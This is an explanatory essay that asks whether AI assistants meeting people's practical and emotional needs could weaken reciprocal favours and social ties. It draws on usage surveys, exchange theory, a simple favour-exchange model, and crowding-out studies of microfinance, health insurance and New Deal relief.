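# Can AI that meets individual needs weaken the reciprocal bonds between people?

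## The claim and the terms it uses

People form and keep many of their ties by needing one another. They ask for a recipe, a lift or a second opinion, help others in the same way, and learn over time whom they can count on. AI systems such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, now meet many of these individual needs at any hour, without anyone owing a favour. Some writers and researchers worry that this convenience makes people rely on each other less, which weakens friendships, neighbourhoods and eventually institutions.

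In *Let Me Google that For You*, the essayist Littlejohn describes phoning his father, a financial advisor, with a tax-planning question. Halfway through, he apologised because he could have asked ChatGPT. His father didn't know the answer and asked ChatGPT himself during the call. They spent the rest of the call talking about why people need help from other people. If Littlejohn had asked ChatGPT first, he would probably have got much the same answer sooner, and he would not have called his father.

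The worry is a claim about cause and effect, and it has four links:

1. AI meets a need that people used to meet for one another.
2. The person with the need therefore asks other people less.
3. Fewer requests leave people with fewer ties, or weaker ones.
4. Weaker ties damage the groups and institutions that depend on them.

Any of these links can fail, and later sections test each one. When an assistant answers a question that would otherwise have gone to a search engine, or to nobody, it doesn't replace an exchange between people. Someone may consult the AI and talk to people anyway, as Littlejohn and his father did. Friends who no longer swap recipes may find other reasons to call. And a town council might function well enough even when residents hardly know one another, if law, salaries and habit are mostly what keep it running.

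A link can also hold only in some cases, which shrinks the effect at each step. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one in four of the questions people type into an assistant would otherwise have gone to a person, and that one in four of those conversations would have helped the relationship. Then one question in sixteen replaces a conversation that would have helped a relationship. That is a small share, but it would add up for someone who asks dozens of questions a day.

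### Favours, ties and loneliness

The claim depends on reciprocity, which means giving help in the expectation, usually unspoken, of help in return. For example, a woman waters her neighbour's tomatoes in July, and he clears the snow from her drive in January without either of them mentioning the earlier favour. Generalised reciprocity extends this to a group, whose members help people who may never repay them and trust that others in the group will help them. Littlejohn's example is a church or school community whose members trade carpools, babysitting, cooked meals and borrowed power tools each week. A family that receives meals may never cook for the people who brought them.

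An AI system takes part in neither arrangement. It "asks nothing of us in return", according to *Insisting on What AI Still Can’t Replace*, an essay from Einhorn Collaborative, a grantmaker that works on social connection. This is pleasant for the user, but it also means nobody else gets the chance to be useful. Littlejohn thinks people need to be needed, so he sometimes asks a friend or colleague for a fact he could have looked up. He reports that this has increased trust and respect on both sides. This is his own impression, but older theories of how favours bind people are consistent with it.

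Many of the ties at stake are weak ties, meaning acquaintances rather than close friends or relatives, such as a parent one knows from the school gate or a colleague two floors up. People often ask them small practical questions because they happen to know about visas or boilers, and little else may keep the acquaintance going. If AI weakens any ties, it seems most likely to weaken these. Weak ties are part of social capital, which is the networks, trust and norms of mutual help that let people get things done together. A street has some social capital when residents who want a pedestrian crossing know which neighbours to ask for help and can expect a few of them to come to the meeting.

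Loneliness is the feeling that one has less or poorer social contact than one wants. Social isolation is having few social contacts, whether or not one feels lonely. A retired man who sees his daughter on Sundays and nobody else all week is isolated, but he may be content. A student in a crowded hall of residence with no one to confide in is lonely without being isolated. This difference matters for AI because a chatbot could make a person feel less lonely while that person sees no more people than before, or fewer.

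Displacement occurs when using a technology replaces contact with people. This can happen because the technology takes up the time, as when someone spends the evening talking to a chatbot instead of visiting a friend. It can also happen because the technology removes the reason for contact. For example, someone may have five minutes to call a friend about a recipe but not do so because the answer is already on the screen.

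### A substitute for company, or one reason fewer to call

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is an AI system that people use, or that a company designed, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Because it gives users someone to talk to, or something that feels like it, they may look for human company less, which could weaken their ties to other people.

People use a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, mostly for information, writing and practical tasks. It removes practical reasons to contact other people without offering company in their place. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for a time, describes two ways this could happen. An assistant can directly replace somebody, as when a user asks it for a recipe instead of asking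 a relative, or brainstorms with it instead of with a colleague. It can also take over a task that would have incidentally brought the user into contact with others. A student who gets a summary of the reading from a chatbot may not have wanted to avoid the study group, but now has less reason to go.

None of this began with AI. Littlejohn asks when his readers last stopped a local for directions, or took a restaurant tip from a person and not from a review site. What Zhao and colleagues think may be different now is the breadth, because one system handles cooking, contracts and a strange rash alike. Users do seem to widen their habits. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which draws on the company's own records, people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. (The count of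 tasks is a running total and can only rise, so the growth in messages is the better sign.)

The two routes would also differ in how easily people notice them. A person who opens a companion app on a Friday night knows, more or less, what it is replacing, but hardly anyone who asks an AI about a boiler notices the conversation they would otherwise have had with an uncle.

### Rival predictions

Other people expect the same systems to leave human contact unharmed, or to increase it. One argument is that AI gives people more time to see each other. If an assistant helps its user finish a report by four o'clock, the user can be at a friend's house by five. Zhao and colleagues consider this possibility alongside displacement, and Littlejohn reports a version of it from AI optimists, who expect machines to take over drudgery and free people for more meaningful things. On this view, people may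 well make fewer requests of each other but spend more time together, so fewer requests need not weaken their ties.

AI may also help people who have nobody. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's assistant, mentions users who said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In these cases the argument fails at its first step, because there was no human help for AI to replace.

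AI may also help people practise for conversations with each other. Even the Einhorn Collaborative essay, which insists that AI cannot reciprocate, accepts that it might. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 40% had used it to practise conversations or social skills, and the share was 47% among those who find it hard to make friends. A survey of this kind can't show whether such practice leads to more conversations with people.

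These could all be true at once for different people. The average effect might be near zero if isolated people gained a confidant while sociable people slowly lost touch with their friends.

### How many people use AI, and for what

By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The fullest account of its use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Nearly 80% were about practical guidance, information or writing. Zhao and colleagues, citing the study's analysis of over 1.1 million conversations, put the shares at 28.8%, 24.4% and 23.9% respectively. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, so the typical exchange was about a part of life where family and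 friends used to be the obvious people to ask. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The share was 3.2% in the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected from their own participants in 2026.

Although these numbers make emotional use look marginal, surveys of people suggest it is common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, questioned a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before a month-long chatbot trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. People who sign up for such a trial may be more likely than most to use a chatbot, so the true national figure could be lower. But a newer survey, Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that a similar share of regular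 users, 31%, turned to such systems for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions.

The two kinds of figure don't contradict each other, because one counts messages and the other counts people. If someone sends fifty messages in a month and one is about a quarrel with a brother, that is only 2% of their messages, but they still count as one person in the survey figure. The ChatGPT data also leave out companion apps, but few people in the UK survey had used one. Of those who had used AI for company or support, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% a product designed for companionship. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives these as shares of that third of respondents, not of all adults, which puts dedicated companion products at under 2% of the sample. The two routes therefore distinguish uses more than products, since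 the same ChatGPT account can remove a reason to phone a sister and, at another time, stand in for her.

American adults report less emotional use. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Of all adults, 42% used them to search for information, the most common use, while 20% had sought medical advice, 10% emotional support or advice, and 4% companionship. Emotional use is more common among adults under 30, one in five of whom get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

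Estimates of how many teenagers use AI for company depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2025 Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported that 72% had ever used one. Education Week (2025) noted that confusion over what counts as a companion may have inflated this widely cited figure somewhat. That autumn, Pew Research Center asked 13- to 17-year-olds about particular uses of chatbots for *How Teens Use and View AI*. It found that 57% had used them to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork, but only 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Pew's narrower questions are the safer guide to how many teenagers use chatbots for company.

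Most surveys record what people use AI for, but not whom they choose it over. Common Sense Media came closer in its 2026 survey by asking children and teenagers whom they would go to first.

| Topic | A trusted adult first | An AI chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork or homework | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Decisions about their future | 75% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |

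Another 32% would take their feelings to a friend. Children would turn to AI most for homework, where 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds would try a chatbot first, compared with 14% of those aged 9 to 12. For now, they seem much more likely to turn to AI for practical help than for emotional support. But these answers are hypothetical, and older teenagers may have gone to their parents less even before chatbots.

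### Why usage figures are not enough

Pew also asked adults whether chatbots affect their relationships. Six per cent thought they help, 7% thought they hurt, and 35%, or about seven in ten of those who use them, saw no effect. This is some evidence against large, obvious harm, but weaker evidence against the practical route, where the loss would be conversations that never happened.

Chat records have a similar limitation. Anthropic examined a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% sought personal guidance, mostly on health, careers, relationships and money. In 22% of cases people mentioned other sources of support, including family, friends and professionals, so a fair number were using AI in addition to other help. But the company acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom its users would have asked instead, and the first two links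 of the claim depend on that.

Experiments such as randomised trials can get closer to an answer. A trial assigns people to groups at random and changes one thing for one group, for instance by giving its members a chatbot or taking one away. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck comes from the change and not from the sort of person who chooses to use AI.

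To compare studies that use different questionnaires, researchers often state the size of such a difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the SD on a loneliness scale is 10 points, a small effect of 0.1 SD shifts the group's average by one point, and a moderate effect of 0.5 SD shifts it by five.

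## How exchanging favours holds a relationship together

The third link of the claim, from fewer requests to weaker ties, assumes that favours help hold a relationship together. Many anthropologists and sociologists think that people do each other favours because they are friends, but also that they come to trust each other partly by giving and returning help. If favours were only a result of friendship, AI could take them over and leave the friendship as it was.

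### Why favours build trust

The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss observed that gifts are voluntary in theory, but in many societies people give and repay them because they feel obliged to. The sociologist Peter Blau built on this in *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964). One of his examples is the Kula, a ceremonial exchange of gifts among islanders in the western Pacific. A man who received a Kula gift had to return one of equal worth after some time. He chose the return gift himself, and his partner might be angry about a poor one but could not haggle over it or force him to improve it. Through these exchanges each man gained a few friends nearby and some allies in distant, dangerous districts.

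Blau thought that everyday favours work in much the same way. When someone buys a house, a contract fixes what each side owes. Someone who gives a dinner party expects an invitation back but can't bargain over what kind of party it will be, though both sides know that a quick lunch would be a poor return for a formal dinner. A bank hardly needs to trust a house buyer because it can repossess the house if the payments stop, but the host has to trust the guests. When the guests invite the host back, they show that they return favours without being made to.

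This kind of trust usually starts small. In another of Blau's examples, a worker helps a colleague a few times. If the colleague never helps in return, the worker has lost little and can stop. If the colleague does, both can risk a larger favour next time. An AI assistant can most easily take over the small favours that start this process, such as checking a formula or explaining a form. Two colleagues who never trade such favours may find it harder to learn whether they could rely on each other for something bigger.

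Favours don't always make people equals, however. Blau describes a junior professional who gets advice from a respected senior colleague and offers admiration in return. When admiration is no longer enough to get more of the senior colleague's time, the junior starts doing odd jobs for him. Some people would gladly avoid feeling indebted like this at work, and they can by asking an AI assistant instead.

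Writers on exchange have disagreed about why people return favours. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960), in *The Norm of Reciprocity*, pointed to a moral rule that people should help those who have helped them, and suggested that moral codes everywhere include it. Blau accepted that the rule exists but thought it only reinforced a more basic motive, the wish to keep receiving favours.

If Blau is right, people who get what they need from AI have less reason to return a neighbour's favours. But if people return favours mainly because of the moral rule, they will still do so, and existing ties have some protection. Even a strong rule applies only to people who have accepted help, though, so someone who asks ChatGPT instead of a neighbour has no favour to return.

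### Favours and bargains in the laboratory

The sociologist Linda Molm and her colleagues tested Blau's ideas about trust in a series of experiments comparing two kinds of exchange. In reciprocal exchange, each person gives without knowing whether the other will give anything back. In negotiated exchange, the two first agree on binding terms. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, found that reciprocal exchange produced more trust and a stronger emotional commitment to the partner. A partner's good behaviour also raised trust more when there was no agreement. This fits Blau's account, since a partner who gives when they could have kept everything offers better evidence of being trustworthy than one who carries out a binding deal.

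Another sociologist, Edward Lawler, had given a reason to expect a different result. He argued that negotiation should bind people more closely, because two people who reach a deal have achieved something together and may credit their relationship for the good feeling.

A later experiment looked at why bargaining might have the opposite effect. For *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange* (2006), Molm, Jessica Collett and David Schaefer had 40 students sit alone at computers and earn money by exchanging points with two partners. The students believed the partners were other people, but both were computer programs, which allowed the researchers to give every student a similar deal. One partner offered small, equal exchanges. The other offered much larger ones but always gained more than the student, about 14 points for every 10.

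In the negotiated version, the student and this second partner had up to five rounds of offers to divide 24 points. In the simplest reciprocal version, the student could give the partner 14 points on each turn without any discussion, and the program returned the gift about ten times out of fourteen.

Students in both versions noticed that the partner was doing better than they were. Yet those in the reciprocal version rated the partner 1.93 points fairer on a seven-point scale than those who bargained did, and they exchanged with that partner twice as often. The researchers think this is because bargaining makes it obvious that one person's gain is the other's loss. To check this, they also tested two intermediate versions. When partners could choose how much to give, the difference in fairness shrank by 47%. It shrank by a further 17% when the giver also had to go without whatever the partner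 received. People seem to tolerate unequal favours more easily when it is hard to track who gains more.

These experiments were small, with ten students in each version, and the students were strangers playing for a cent or two per point. A more basic problem with applying them to AI is that they compare favours with bargains, whereas an assistant removes some exchanges altogether. The experiments support the idea that unbargained favours are unusually good at building trust, but they don't measure what happens to two people who stop exchanging favours.

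Reciprocity also seems to matter in groups where people don't repay each other directly. Molm, Collett and Schaefer added this kind of exchange, called generalised exchange, to the comparison in 2007 and found that it produced the most solidarity, followed by reciprocal exchange and then negotiated exchange.

Outside the laboratory, *Social Influence and Reciprocity in Online Gift Giving*, by Kizilcec, Bakshy and colleagues, examined 1.5 million gift exchanges on Facebook and found that receiving a gift made people 56% more likely to give one later.

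### How much need can AI remove before people stop helping?

A simple model of repeated favours suggests an answer. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the logic and don't estimate anything about real friendships.

Take two neighbours, Maya and Tom. In each period, say a week, each of them needs help with probability p. Help is worth b to the person who gets it and costs the giver c. Both care slightly less about next week than about this week, so they multiply the value of anything a week away by δ, a number just below 1. (δ can also reflect the chance that one of them will move away.)

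Suppose that Tom needs help today and Maya would rather stay at home. If she refuses, she saves c. But Tom then stops helping her, she stops helping him, and she loses whatever the arrangement would have brought her from next week onwards. In an average week this is a probability p of receiving b, minus a probability p of having to pay c, which comes to p(b − c). Next week's share counts δ times as much as it would today, the following week's δ² times as much, and so on. These weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). Maya therefore does better by helping as long as

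c ≤ δp(b − c)/(1 − δ)

Let b = 10, c = 4, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.98. An average week of the arrangement is worth 0.6 to Maya, and the weights on future weeks add up to 49, so the arrangement's future is worth 29.4 to her. If she refused to help, she would save 4 but lose 29.4, so she helps, and Tom does the same when his turn comes.

Now suppose both of them have a free AI that supplies value a whenever they need something. Human help then adds only b − a to what the AI already provides. Blau noticed a similar effect with human experts. Someone who is stuck gets a lot from the first five minutes of advice, but much less from another five minutes after half an hour. If the AI has already given most of that half hour's advice, Tom has less to add.

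With a = 5, the future of the arrangement is worth 4.9 to Maya, slightly more than the 4 she saves by refusing to help, so the helping continues. With a = 5.5, the future is worth only 2.45 to her, so the helping stops, even though Tom's help would still add 4.5 to what the AI provides and he would give up only 4 to provide it.

Both neighbours are then slightly worse off than before they had AI. Mutual help used to bring each 0.6 a week on average, while the AI alone brings 0.55. In this example, an AI worth between about 5.2 and 6 is good enough to end their arrangement but too weak to make up for the loss. Above 6, they are better off than before, at least if they place no value on seeing each other.

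AI might instead meet some needs completely and leave others untouched. If it covers a share of the occasions on which Maya and Tom need help, the value of the future falls by the same share, and they keep helping each other until that share reaches about 86%. However, they see much less of each other long before then. At first they help each other about ten times a year in total. If AI covers 80% of those occasions, they do so about twice a year, although each is still willing to help whenever the other asks.

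Real friendships probably don't end as abruptly as the model implies. Maya and Tom have nobody else to turn to, but most people have several friends who could help with the same thing. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange*, by the economist Oğuzhan Çelebi (2024), models relationships that can partly replace one another. People in this model can settle into helping on some occasions but not others. Çelebi doesn't consider AI, but an assistant would be a little like an extra friend who is always free and never needs anything. This suggests that help between people might decline gradually as AI improves.

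### When nobody keeps score

Most people would be hurt to learn that a close friend had weighed up a favour the way Maya does. The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguish exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit because they have received one, from communal relationships, in which they give it because the other person needs it. Shopkeepers and customers have the first kind, and most families and close friends hope to have the second.

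In Faculti's *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (2023), Clark discusses experiments that support the distinction. When people had done someone a favour, receiving something in return made them like that person more if they wanted an exchange relationship, but less if they wanted a communal one. For example, someone who drives a friend to hospital and gets petrol money the next morning may feel that the friend has treated a kindness as a transaction.

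Another psychologist, Batson, argued that the two kinds of relationship differ less than they seem to, because people who want to be close to someone may follow the rules of a close relationship just to be liked. Clark and Mills (1993), in *The Difference between Communal and Exchange Relationships*, replied that this can't explain all the findings. Even where it is true, they said, it doesn't contradict the distinction, because the two kinds of relationship still have different rules even if people follow them for selfish reasons.

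To account roughly for this objection in the model, suppose that the person who receives help also gets something worth v from the contact itself, such as the conversation while Tom fixes Maya's tap. In the earlier example, helping stopped when the AI was worth 5.5. With v = 1, the future is worth 7.35 and helping continues, so a fairly small pleasure in each other's company is enough to save the arrangement. If the helper enjoys the visit too, the favour is less of a burden and the arrangement is safer still.

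Relationships between acquaintances have less to protect them, because acquaintances tend to need each other less often and may not care much whether they meet. The table compares three invented relationships, each with b = 10, c = 4 and δ = 0.98. Each acquaintance needs help with probability 0.02 a week, or about once a year.

| Relationship | Helping lasts until the AI is worth about | Or until it covers about this share of occasions |
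|---|---|---|
| Close friends (p = 0.1, v = 1) | 6.2 | 88% |
| Neighbours (p = 0.1, v = 0) | 5.2 | 86% |
| Acquaintances (p = 0.02, v = 0) | 1.9 | 32% |

The model therefore predicts that AI will damage weak ties more than close ones. Even an assistant that gives far worse help than a knowledgeable acquaintance could be good enough that the user and the acquaintance stop exchanging favours.

AI could weaken close friendships too. In a communal relationship people respond to need, so they have to know about it. A woman who works through a frightening test result with an AI assistant may never mention it to her brother, who would have come round that evening. And since v arises only when people meet, each favour that AI replaces also means less time together. Close friends can make up for this by meeting for no particular reason, but acquaintances are less likely to.

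### Why losing one tie can endanger others

So far, the model treats each pair in isolation. But many people exchange favours so rarely that, according to the model, they shouldn't bother. If Maya and Tom each had only a 0.01 probability of needing help in a given week, their future together would be worth 2.94, too little to ever justify giving up 4 to do a favour.

The economists Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) explain in *Social Capital and Social Quilts* how friends in common can solve this problem. Suppose that Maya and Tom both exchange favours with a third neighbour, Priya, and that each of the three ties is worth 2.94 to the people in it. If Maya refuses to help Tom, she loses her tie with him. She and Priya then have no friend in common, and a tie worth 2.94 can't survive without one. Maya therefore loses both ties, worth 5.88 together, which is more than the 4 she would save by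 refusing. Priya doesn't have to be angry with Maya or want to punish her, because she stops helping once her favours to Maya are no longer worth the effort.

*A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson, 2017) defines "favor capital" as a person's ability to exchange favours safely because of repeated contact and a good position in a network. One way to measure it is to count the friends with whom a person has another friend in common. By this measure, someone whose ten friends all know one another has a lot of favor capital, while someone whose ten friends have never met has none, though they may do well as a go-between.

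The arrangement that protects these ties also allows damage to spread. If Tom and Priya helped each other only with paperwork, and AI now does it for both of them, their tie lapses. Tom then has no friend in common with Maya, so he loses only 2.94 by refusing her a favour. He stops helping Maya, and so does Priya. All three ties have ended, although AI replaced the favours in only one of them and Maya may never have used it.

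This breakdown spreads only so far. Jackson and colleagues show that, when everyone is in a similar position, the most robust networks look like quilts, made up of small groups in which everyone exchanges favours with everyone else. Neighbouring groups are joined by a shared member. If Maya also belongs to a trio at her choir, her ties there still support one another after the trio on her street has fallen apart.

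In 75 villages in rural India, Jackson and colleagues found that it was very common for two people who exchanged favours to have a friend in common, as the theory predicts. This doesn't prove that the shared friend keeps the favours going, since people also tend to meet through their friends. It would be more informative to watch such a network when help arrives from outside, as economists did in some Indian villages when formal lenders moved in.

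## What happened when credit, insurance and public welfare replaced help from neighbours

Economists call it crowding out when people help each other less because a formal source, such as a bank, an insurer or the state, provides the same help. In several places, researchers have measured social ties or favours before and after such a source arrived. These studies are the best real-world tests so far of whether people drift apart once they can meet a need without each other.

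### Small loans in Indian villages

In 2006 the Indian organisation Bharatha Swamukti Samsthe (BSS), which makes small loans to poor households, planned to start lending in 75 villages in the state of Karnataka. By the end of 2010 it had reached 43 of them. A crisis in the small-loan industry then halted its expansion, so the other 32 never got the loans. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues mapped the ties between households in all 75 villages before the lending began and again in 2012 (*Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, 2024).

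Researchers asked adults about 12 kinds of contact, including whom they visited, whom they prayed with, who lent them money or kerosene, and who gave them advice. They counted two households as tied if a member of one had any of these contacts with a member of the other. In the villages that never got the loans, 11.4% of all possible pairs of households had a tie in 2006. By 2012, the share of pairs with a tie had fallen by about 1.3 percentage points more in the villages that got the loans than in those that didn't, a relative loss of 11%. If the loans had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, so the overall result is only suggestive.

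More surprisingly, the loss seems to have extended beyond borrowers' ties. Only 18.5% of households in the lending villages borrowed from BSS, and nearly half of their ties would have had to disappear to account for the whole decline, which the researchers thought implausible. They therefore sorted all households by how likely they were to borrow. BSS lent only to households with a woman aged 18 to 57, and it told certain villagers, such as teachers and shopkeepers, about the loans first, so households far from those people were less likely to hear of them. The researchers could sort households the same way in villages that BSS never reached, which gave them a fair comparison.

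| Ties that existed in 2006 | Still there in 2012, villages without loans | Still there in 2012, villages with loans |
|---|---|---|
| Between two unlikely borrowers | 48.2% | 42.4% |
| Between a likely and an unlikely borrower | 45.7% | 40.8% |
| Between two likely borrowers | 49.0% | 47.1% |

Households that were unlikely to borrow lost ties with each other at least as often as they lost ties with likely borrowers. The small drop between two likely borrowers could easily be chance. (Whether unlikely borrowers really fared worse than likely ones is less certain, because the gap between them shrinks once the researchers allow for wealth, caste and position in the network.)

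In the lending villages, ties between two unlikely borrowers who gave each other advice were also 5.0 percentage points less likely to survive, and ties between those who lent each other money or goods were 5.2 points less likely. Loans don't provide advice on problems such as a child's illness, so the villagers hadn't simply found a better source of advice.

### Why people who never borrowed lost ties

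The theory of friends in common, from the previous section, could explain part of this. If a borrower stops helping two neighbours, the tie between those neighbours loses its support. By that reasoning, loans should have had little effect on ties among three households that were all unlikely to borrow. But in villages with loans, only 17.4% of such trios still had all three ties in 2012, compared with 25.2% in villages without loans.

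Banerjee and colleagues propose another explanation, which starts from how villagers meet. Villagers usually go to the tea shop or the town square and see who is there, rather than arranging to meet each acquaintance. They enjoy going, but it takes time, and they go partly for the chance of seeing people who are useful or good company.

When the loans arrive, borrowers have less need of neighbours who might lend to them. They may also have less cash to lend, because they make weekly repayments. So they go to the tea shop less often. A man who hasn't borrowed now finds fewer people there, and the borrowers he does meet are less interested in keeping up ties with him, so he goes less often too. As a result, two men who have never borrowed see each other less, and some of these ties lapse even though the men could still be as useful to each other as before. People also swap advice and gossip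 at the tea shop, so their ties for sharing information weaken along with the financial ones.

When villagers go to the tea shop less often, their meetings there fall by a larger proportion than their visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each villager goes on half of all days, independently of the others. Any two of them will both be there on a quarter of days. If each cuts his visits by a fifth, to 40% of days, any two will both be there on only 16% of days, so they lose more than a third of their meetings.

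In the researchers' simulations, non-borrowers can even lose more than borrowers if they had gained a lot from knowing borrowers, who had gained much less in return. The researchers don't claim this is the only possible mechanism, but they rule out some alternatives. For instance, the loans didn't make the villages so prosperous that nobody needed neighbours any more.

BSS didn't choose at random which villages got loans, and the villages it reached were larger on average. A second study in the same paper avoids this problem. In Hyderabad, another lender, Spandana, randomly picked 52 of 104 neighbourhoods to enter first and entered the rest two years later. When the researchers surveyed the city in 2012, two households in an early neighbourhood were about 22% less likely to have a tie than two in a late one. This overall result also falls just short of statistical significance, but the loss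 among unlikely borrowers is clearly significant. Spandana had stopped lending everywhere in 2010, so the ties hadn't recovered after two years in which neither group could get its loans.

The loss seems to have made it harder for unlikely borrowers to maintain their spending when their income fell. For every 100 rupees of income they lost, they cut non-food spending by about 6 rupees in late neighbourhoods and about 13 in early ones, probably in part because those in early neighbourhoods had fewer people to borrow from. Likely borrowers showed no such difference.

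Formal finance doesn't always weaken ties between people. Banerjee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Nepal in which people who received savings accounts kept more of their existing ties and formed new ones with people who had no account. In a similar trial in Kenya, savings accounts increased the amount of money people gave each other. One plausible reason is that savings give people something to share, whereas loans have to be repaid. Members of some microfinance groups that met regularly also got to know each other better. Whether a new service weakens ties may depend as much on how able and willing people still are to help others as on the need it meets.

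### Health insurance and money from relatives

Ghana's government introduced national health insurance district by district, mostly in 2005 and 2006. Before that, many people relied on relatives and neighbours to help pay their medical bills. Strupat and Klohn (2018), in *Crowding out of solidarity?*, used household surveys from 90 districts to compare people interviewed before and after their own district started the scheme. The value of the money and goods that people regularly gave to other households fell by 40%. The value of what people received fell by only 18%, a drop that was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Since every gift has a recipient, the two figures should be similar. The researchers suggest that people may forget favours they would have to return because it suits them to do so.

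The fall in giving is large for a scheme that had been running for eight months on average and had enrolled only 19% of the population by the end of 2006. Strupat and Klohn think people may give less as soon as insurance is available, whether or not the person in need has bought it. Lenel and Steiner's *Insurance and Solidarity* (2017) supports this with an experiment in Cambodia. Half the participants risked losing much of the money they had been given, and the other half could share theirs with those who lost. Those who could share gave significantly less to people who had chosen not to buy insurance than to people who had never been offered it.

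Something similar could happen with AI. Littlejohn apologised to his father for asking a question that ChatGPT could have answered, although his father didn't seem to mind. If others start to feel that such questions are an imposition, people who don't use AI will also find it harder to ask for help.

Insurance left mutual help intact in at least one case. In *Does Index Insurance Crowd In or Crowd Out Informal Risk Sharing?* (2019), Takahashi, Barrett and Ikegami randomly varied the incentives for livestock herders in southern Ethiopia to buy insurance. Herders who bought it were just as willing to help others through the customary arrangements, and there was weak evidence that they were more willing to help someone who had insurance. However, the researchers asked about hypothetical gifts, and people may say they would give more than they actually would. This kind of insurance also pays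 according to a general index of conditions, not each herder's own losses, so herders may still need neighbours' help with losses it doesn't cover.

The Ethiopian result is less typical than the Ghanaian one. *Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?* (Nikolov and Bonci, 2020) reviewed studies of public benefits in low- and middle-income countries. The median estimate of crowding out was about 46% for aid to the poor, 27% for pensions and 21% for other insurance. In many of these studies, 46% means that relatives and friends give 46 cents less for each extra dollar from the state. But the estimates range from zero to more than 90%, and 5 of the 14 pension studies found little or no effect. Estimates for rich countries tend to be smaller. In one American study, families gave 12 cents less for each extra dollar of public welfare.

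These figures measure money, which is a poor guide to how close people are. Nikolov and Bonci describe two reasons why a son might support his elderly mother. If he sends money because she is poor, he can send less once she has a pension, and he may still love and visit her as much as before. If he sends it partly because she looks after his children, the pension makes her less dependent on him, and he may have to send more to keep her help. So a drop in payments might mean only that a relative no longer has to pay a hospital bill. The microfinance study is more worrying because it also recorded a loss of visits, advice and company.

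### Churches and lodges in the United States

American churches provided much of the help for the poor before the New Deal introduced federal relief programmes in the 1930s. It is hard to tell how far those programmes replaced church charity, because the Depression both increased the need for relief and reduced donations to churches. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out during the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman (2005) addressed this partly by using differences in relief spending that came from institutional limits on what states could spend rather than from how poor their residents were. They estimate that the New Deal reduced church charity by 30%, which explains nearly all of its decline between 1933 and 1939.

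That decline equalled only about 3% of New Deal spending, so people in need gained far more from government relief than they lost from the churches. Yet the churches gave up almost a third of their charitable work. The same could be true of AI. Even if few of the questions people ask an assistant would otherwise have gone to a friend, those few might be a large share of the questions friends used to ask each other.

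Clergy of very different political views welcomed the New Deal, according to the religion magazine Arc. They wanted the poor to get help, and they recognised that the Depression had drained their own ability to provide it. Many church leaders therefore didn't see the New Deal as the government pushing them aside.

Crowding out also depends on how much informal help there is to lose. In *Diversity and Crowd-out*, Hungerman examined United Methodist churches from 1984 to 2000, a period when the government expanded a benefit for poor people with disabilities. The churches cut their charitable spending in response, but almost all the cuts came in relatively homogeneous communities. Racially diverse communities, which had less such charity to begin with, showed only modest signs of crowding out.

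Fraternal societies, such as the Odd Fellows, combined help with companionship more closely than most churches did. Members paid dues, met at a local lodge and could count on help when they fell ill. In *From Mutual Aid to the Welfare State*, Beito (2000) conservatively estimates that a third of American men belonged to a lodge in 1910. The societies also ran hospitals, orphanages, job exchanges and homes for the elderly. A man who joined for the sick pay would also have met his neighbours at the lodge. Once an insurer or the government offered the same protection, he had one less reason to go there.

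It is unclear how much of the societies' decline public welfare explains. Beito blames both the growing welfare state and changing cultural attitudes, and the societies kept up their mutual aid into the early years of the Depression. Commercial insurers and employers also offered competing cover, and Americans had new ways to spend their evenings. These causes are hard to separate because this history lacks the comparison between places that makes the Indian and Ghanaian studies convincing.

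Critics of the lodges doubt that their decline was such a loss. The sociologist Jason Kaufman argued in *For the Common Good?* that the lodges sorted Americans by race, sex and ethnic origin, so that members grew closer to people like themselves and further from everyone else. Beito, reviewing the book, found this criticism relentless but worth taking seriously.

### Generous welfare states and trust

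If meeting people's needs through the state generally weakened their ties to each other, the effect should be easy to see in countries with large welfare states. A few studies do find something like it. *Crowding out and in* (Norton, 2011) reports research by Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen in which people in countries with higher welfare spending volunteered less for causes such as health, poverty and housing.

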